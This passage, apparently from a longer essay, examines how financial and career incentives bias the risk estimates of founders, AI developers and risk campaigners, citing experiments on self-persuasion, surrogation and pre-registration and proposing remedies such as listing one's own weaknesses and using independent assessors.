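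The participants were right that confidence was useful. The researchers gave each of them a hint about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some became more or less confident by luck. In the main version of the experiment, each extra 10 points of private confidence raised the interviewers' ratings by about 3 points. A founder who sincerely overrates her machine will therefore tend to raise more money than one who judges it correctly.

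An effect of 4 or 5 points is small next to the founder's jump from 50% to 85%. This may be because participants knew exactly how often the hint was wrong, and those preparing for an interview responded to it in much the same way as everyone else. People seem less able to fool themselves when they know how strong a piece of evidence is. The founder, by contrast, has to decide for herself how much an old sample weakens a test, and almost all the evidence about existential risk requires that kind of judgement.

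Experience doesn't remove the effect either. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied skilled debaters in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). Debating competitions randomly assign people to argue for or against a motion. Once debaters knew their side, they became more confident that it was the stronger one, and their beliefs about relevant facts moved in its favour. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't undo this, and neither did a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but these debaters had no personal interest in the motions and had held their positions for less than a day.

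*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy and colleagues, tested how commissions affect advice. Participants had to recommend one of two investments to a client, and one of the two paid them a commission. Some learned which one before they examined the investments, and others only after they had privately formed an opinion. The first group recommended the investment with the commission more often. Both groups could have lied for the same money, so the difference suggests that many people will give bad advice only if they can first persuade themselves that it is good.

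Taking an indirect route can change what an advocate believes. An advocate who recruits investors by appealing to profit has to make that argument hundreds of times. She may start out seeing profit only as a way to persuade other people, and end up unable to take seriously any evidence that profitable work does little for safety.

### When the measure replaces the goal

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied a related mistake called surrogation, in which managers treat a number as the goal it was meant to stand for. A restaurant owner who wants happy customers might start measuring how quickly the food arrives, and a year later be pleased that everyone eats and leaves within twenty minutes, whether or not they are happy.

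In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi and his co-authors had participants play managers whose company had a strategy and a way of measuring its success. Those whose pay depended on a single measure tended to make decisions as if the measure were the strategy, more so than those whose pay depended on several. A second paper, in 2013, found that managers were less likely to confuse the two if they had helped choose the strategy.

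This mistake differs from the problem with bonuses that Holmström and Milgrom described. A salesman who neglects the pathogen parts because he earns a commission on each machine still knows the parts matter, and he may go back to them if the commission ends. A manager who has come to believe that putting 10,000 machines in hospitals is the same thing as pandemic protection won't go back to them, because she doesn't think she has neglected anything.

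The second paper suggests that the founder is safer from this distortion than the people she hires, because she chose her own strategy. She can help protect them by tracking not only sales but also how many planted samples of an unfamiliar virus the machines detect each year. Then, if sales double while detections fall by half, the year will at least look strange to everyone.

### What AI developers have reason to believe

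People who join an AI company to make AI safer need to believe that the company's good influence outweighs the preparation time the world loses. That comparison involves three estimates, and small errors in each can add up to a wrong decision.

Suppose the company's influence lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, but the company also brings dangerous AI forward by a year, and a year of preparation would have lowered the risk by 1.5 points. Overall, the company raises the risk by half a point. An employee who is 20% too optimistic about each number thinks that the company's influence lowers the risk by 1.2 points, that it brings dangerous AI forward by 0.8 years, and that a year of preparation would lower the risk by 1.2 points. She estimates the harm at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 points and concludes that the company does slightly more good than harm, though none of her three numbers would look unreasonable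 to a colleague.

AI developers can find a high estimate of the danger convenient, though outsiders often check for this bias by asking whether developers play the danger down. If AI has a 25% chance of killing everyone, it seems more urgent for careful people to build it before careless ones do. To justify her job, an employee mainly needs to believe that the danger would be greater without her employer, and she can keep believing that whether she puts the risk at 2% or 25%.

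AI developers sometimes accept unwelcome evidence. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei that AI was advancing too fast, even though slower progress could cost his company a lot of money. The attack was public and hard to explain away, whereas employees can always find some reason to partly discount a worrying test result that only a few of them have seen.

### People whose work depends on the danger

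People who warn about a danger can be biased too, if their careers depend on it. Alexey Guzey makes this argument in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*. He borrows a remark that anyone who wants a problem solved should make it somebody's project rather than somebody's job, which would leave it unsolved. A department set up to deal with a problem will report every year that it has made progress, that the problem has become more pressing, and that it needs more staff. Guzey asks what would happen to Yudkowsky's career if AI turned out not to threaten humanity, and whether anyone would still care about him.

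Discounting unwelcome evidence distorts beliefs equally in either direction. Suppose a campaigner and an AI developer both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone. They read the same ten findings, five alarming and five reassuring, each of which should double or halve the odds. If the campaigner gives the reassuring findings half weight and the developer does the same with the alarming ones, the campaigner ends at 85% and the developer at 15%, and each can accuse the other of ignoring the evidence.

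Averaging the campaigner's and developer's estimates gives an outsider the right answer only if the evidence happens to be evenly balanced. If four findings are alarming and six are reassuring, a fair reader ends at 20%, the campaigner at 67% and the developer at 6%. The average of the campaigner's and developer's estimates is about 36%, almost twice the fair reader's.

Guzey makes an exception for an asteroid ten years from hitting Earth. He thinks working on that would be amazing, because the problem is concrete and people would solve it and move on. The history of asteroid research is a better test of his argument than this hypothetical. Astronomers have built careers on watching for asteroids, and their surveys have greatly lowered estimates of the chance of a large impact. They reported this good news even though it made their own subject less urgent. But anyone with a telescope could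 have caught them exaggerating, and there is no similar check on people who study the danger from future AI.

Yudkowsky is a mixed case. He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build advanced AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he decided that this could be disastrous. He changed his mind about the institute's whole purpose, which people protecting their careers rarely do. But AI was the most important subject in the world on either view, so he didn't need a new job. Guzey contrasts him with Bostrom, who has worked on many subjects and, according to Guzey, now thinks the risks are overblown. But Bostrom is only one person, and his recent argument for building superintelligence quickly doesn't assume that the risk is small.

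Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that people get more money and attention for predicting that human-level AI is near, and meet disapproval in the field for pointing out what current systems can't do. As a result, she argued, the public hears a biased selection of arguments. She also thought that the prospect of powerful AI gave insiders an excuse for keeping their reasoning secret. By "scam" she didn't mean that anyone was consciously lying.

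Critics replied that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias in the other direction. Many AI researchers at the time avoided bold predictions because they feared the field would lose funding and credibility if the excitement collapsed. One reader who had worried about exaggerated claims in 2019 wrote six years later that she had been far too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do. Whatever their motives, people who promoted AI had been right that others underrated it.

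A speaker's motive is a reason to give a claim less weight, but not to think it less likely than if nobody had made it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. An independent scientist would sound the alarm 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so her warning multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the listener's estimate to 90%. A man whose salary depends on the danger would sound the alarm 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. His warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but it still raises the estimate from 50% to 60%.

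### What surveys can tell us

People's estimates of the danger may depend on where they work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, generalists with a good record of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38%. The two groups discussed their reasons for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

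This fits Guzey's suspicion, but it would also fit if the specialists knew more, or if they chose the field because they were already worried. Spamann mentions the same difficulty with practising lawyers, who tend to be too optimistic about their own side but also choose which side to work for. If Anthropic's staff put the risk at 10% and MIRI's put it at 90%, nearly all of them may have held those views before they joined.

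A better study would ask people for their estimates when they apply for a job and again two years later, then compare those who got the job with those who narrowly missed it. If both groups started at 20% and the successful applicants ended at 10% while the others stayed at 20%, the job would be the likely cause of the drop. An AI company could run this study on its own applicants quite cheaply.

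### Which beliefs a market tests

An economist might object that businesses can't fool themselves for long. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite research showing that overconfident traders lose money and that overconfident chief executives make worse acquisitions. A founder who overrates her product should run out of customers, while a charity can go on believing in a useless programme as long as its donors do. This is a real advantage of commercial projects.

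But customers test only the beliefs that affect what they buy. If the founder wrongly thinks her machines detect flu, hospitals will notice within a winter and send them back. If she wrongly thinks the $200 parts would detect a new pandemic in time, nobody will notice until there is one. Sales will look excellent in the meantime, and she may take them as evidence that the whole plan is working.

A company can profit from falsely believing that an extinction risk is imaginary. Suppose an activity has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. One company believes this and spends 5% of its revenue on precautions. Its rival thinks the danger is imaginary and spends nothing. The chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In that case, the rival has had an extra 5% of its revenue to spend every year and may well have taken over the industry. In the remaining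 18% of cases, everyone is dead, so no customers are left to switch to the company that was right.

Investors can't correct this by betting against the rival, because no one would be left to collect on a bet on extinction. They can bet on smaller accidents, and insurers do something similar when they charge careless companies higher premiums. This helps if small accidents have the same causes as large ones, but it helps much less with a risk like an engineered pandemic, which might happen without a smaller one to learn from first.

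### Who can correct a hidden plan

A founder who states her real aim gets criticism from people who have no reason to share her bias. Suppose her reasoning contains a mistake that any knowledgeable reader has a 25% chance of noticing. If eight such people read it independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. If she confides in only two, the chance is about 44%.

The true figure for two people is probably lower, because people who share a secret have usually joined the same plan and tend to miss the same mistakes. An investor who knows only about hospital tests won't ask whether the cheap parts would work in a pandemic. The founder then gets questions only about her income, and she may go months without anyone challenging her on the subject that made her start the company.

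Secrecy also changes what a founder practises saying. If the experiments on persuasion are a good guide, a founder who tells investors for years that her motive is the growing market will come to see that market as more important than she used to. The deceptive pitch is therefore risky for her even if no investor finds out.

A researcher who has to keep some of her reasoning secret can still publish her conclusion, how confident she is, and roughly how much of that confidence depends on things she can't share. Outsiders then at least know which of her beliefs nobody has checked. She can also show the details to someone her critics trust who has no stake in her project.

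### Warnings don't help much, but lists do

Telling people about the bias hardly reduces it. In the last two semesters of Spamann's experiment, half the students read a reminder, just before making their predictions, to now answer as neutral observers. They were about as biased as the other students. In earlier work on the motorcycle case, Babcock and Loewenstein warned participants about the bias in advance. The participants then expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

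A more specific instruction worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who settled | 65% | 96% |
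| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The study was small, so the exact figures are uncertain. The students also considered only one case, which the judge had already decided. A founder who lists weaknesses every January can get so used to writing "hospitals might clean the sensors badly" that it no longer worries her. But the exercise takes ten minutes, and few remedies this easy have done as well in any experiment on this bias.

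Spamann also mentions a study by Mark Schweizer, whose participants estimated each part of a probability calculation separately and then saw what their answers implied. Doing so removed the bias. The founder could do the same with her ten findings by writing down a factor for each and multiplying them. She would see that all five of her 0.71s belonged to bad news. The method would work better if someone else judged each test's reliability before learning its result.

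### Deciding before the money arrives

The motorcycle and investment experiments both suggest that people should form an opinion before they know which opinion would benefit them. A hospital committee can rank rival machines before it learns which manufacturer offers a discount. Someone considering a job at an AI company can write down how dangerous she thinks the company is, and what it would have to do to make her leave, before she learns the salary.

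This comes too late for someone who already has the job, but she can still decide in advance how to treat new evidence. Before the next trial, the founder can write down that she will go back to the expensive parts if the cheap ones miss more than two of ten planted samples. If they miss four, it will be hard for her to blame the age of the samples, because she approved them herself.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a clear benefit. Around 2000, researchers began to register in advance what they would measure, and only 2 of the 25 later trials reported a clear benefit. Better ordinary care may explain part of the fall, since it leaves a new treatment less to improve. But many of the earlier successes probably came from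 researchers who measured several things and emphasised whichever turned out well.

A medical researcher can change what she measures, but doing so leaves a public record. A company that sets its own test can usually change it too. Anthropic, for example, set a test in advance by pledging to pause, then rewrote the pledge when competition made a pause expensive. Its reasons may have been good, but people about to fail a test can nearly always find good reasons to change it. The founder would do better to give her written test, and the right to publish the result, to someone who doesn't work for her.

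### Asking people with nothing at stake

Outside forecasters have no company to defend or field to promote. If the founder asks ten of them whether her cheap parts would have caught the last three outbreaks in time, and they say 40% when she says 90%, she has good reason to question her judgement. But this only works for questions whose answers can be checked. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 before that date, or at all if extinction happens.

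People with no stake can also be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 2.3% that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists, who have a professional interest in AI, came closer, though one question proves little about which group is better at judging extinction risk. An advocate who disagrees strongly with outsiders should therefore check her evidence again, rather than just adopt their number.

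Companies can also assign assessing and selling to different people. Someone who spends the morning persuading hospitals to buy the cheap parts will remember the arguments in their favour much more easily when she assesses the parts that afternoon. A separate assessor hasn't rehearsed those arguments. But if she owns shares in the company or needs its goodwill for her next contract, she has much the same reason as the saleswoman to discount bad news.

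Independent assessors can be biased the other way, because a group that exists to find dangers in AI models does better if it finds some. To reduce this bias, assessors could say in advance what result would count as safe, and be paid the same whatever they find. The founder could hire a laboratory on those terms to test her cheap parts for perhaps $50,000. That is the profit on ten machines without the extra parts, and far less than the cost of fitting thousands of machines with parts that don't work.
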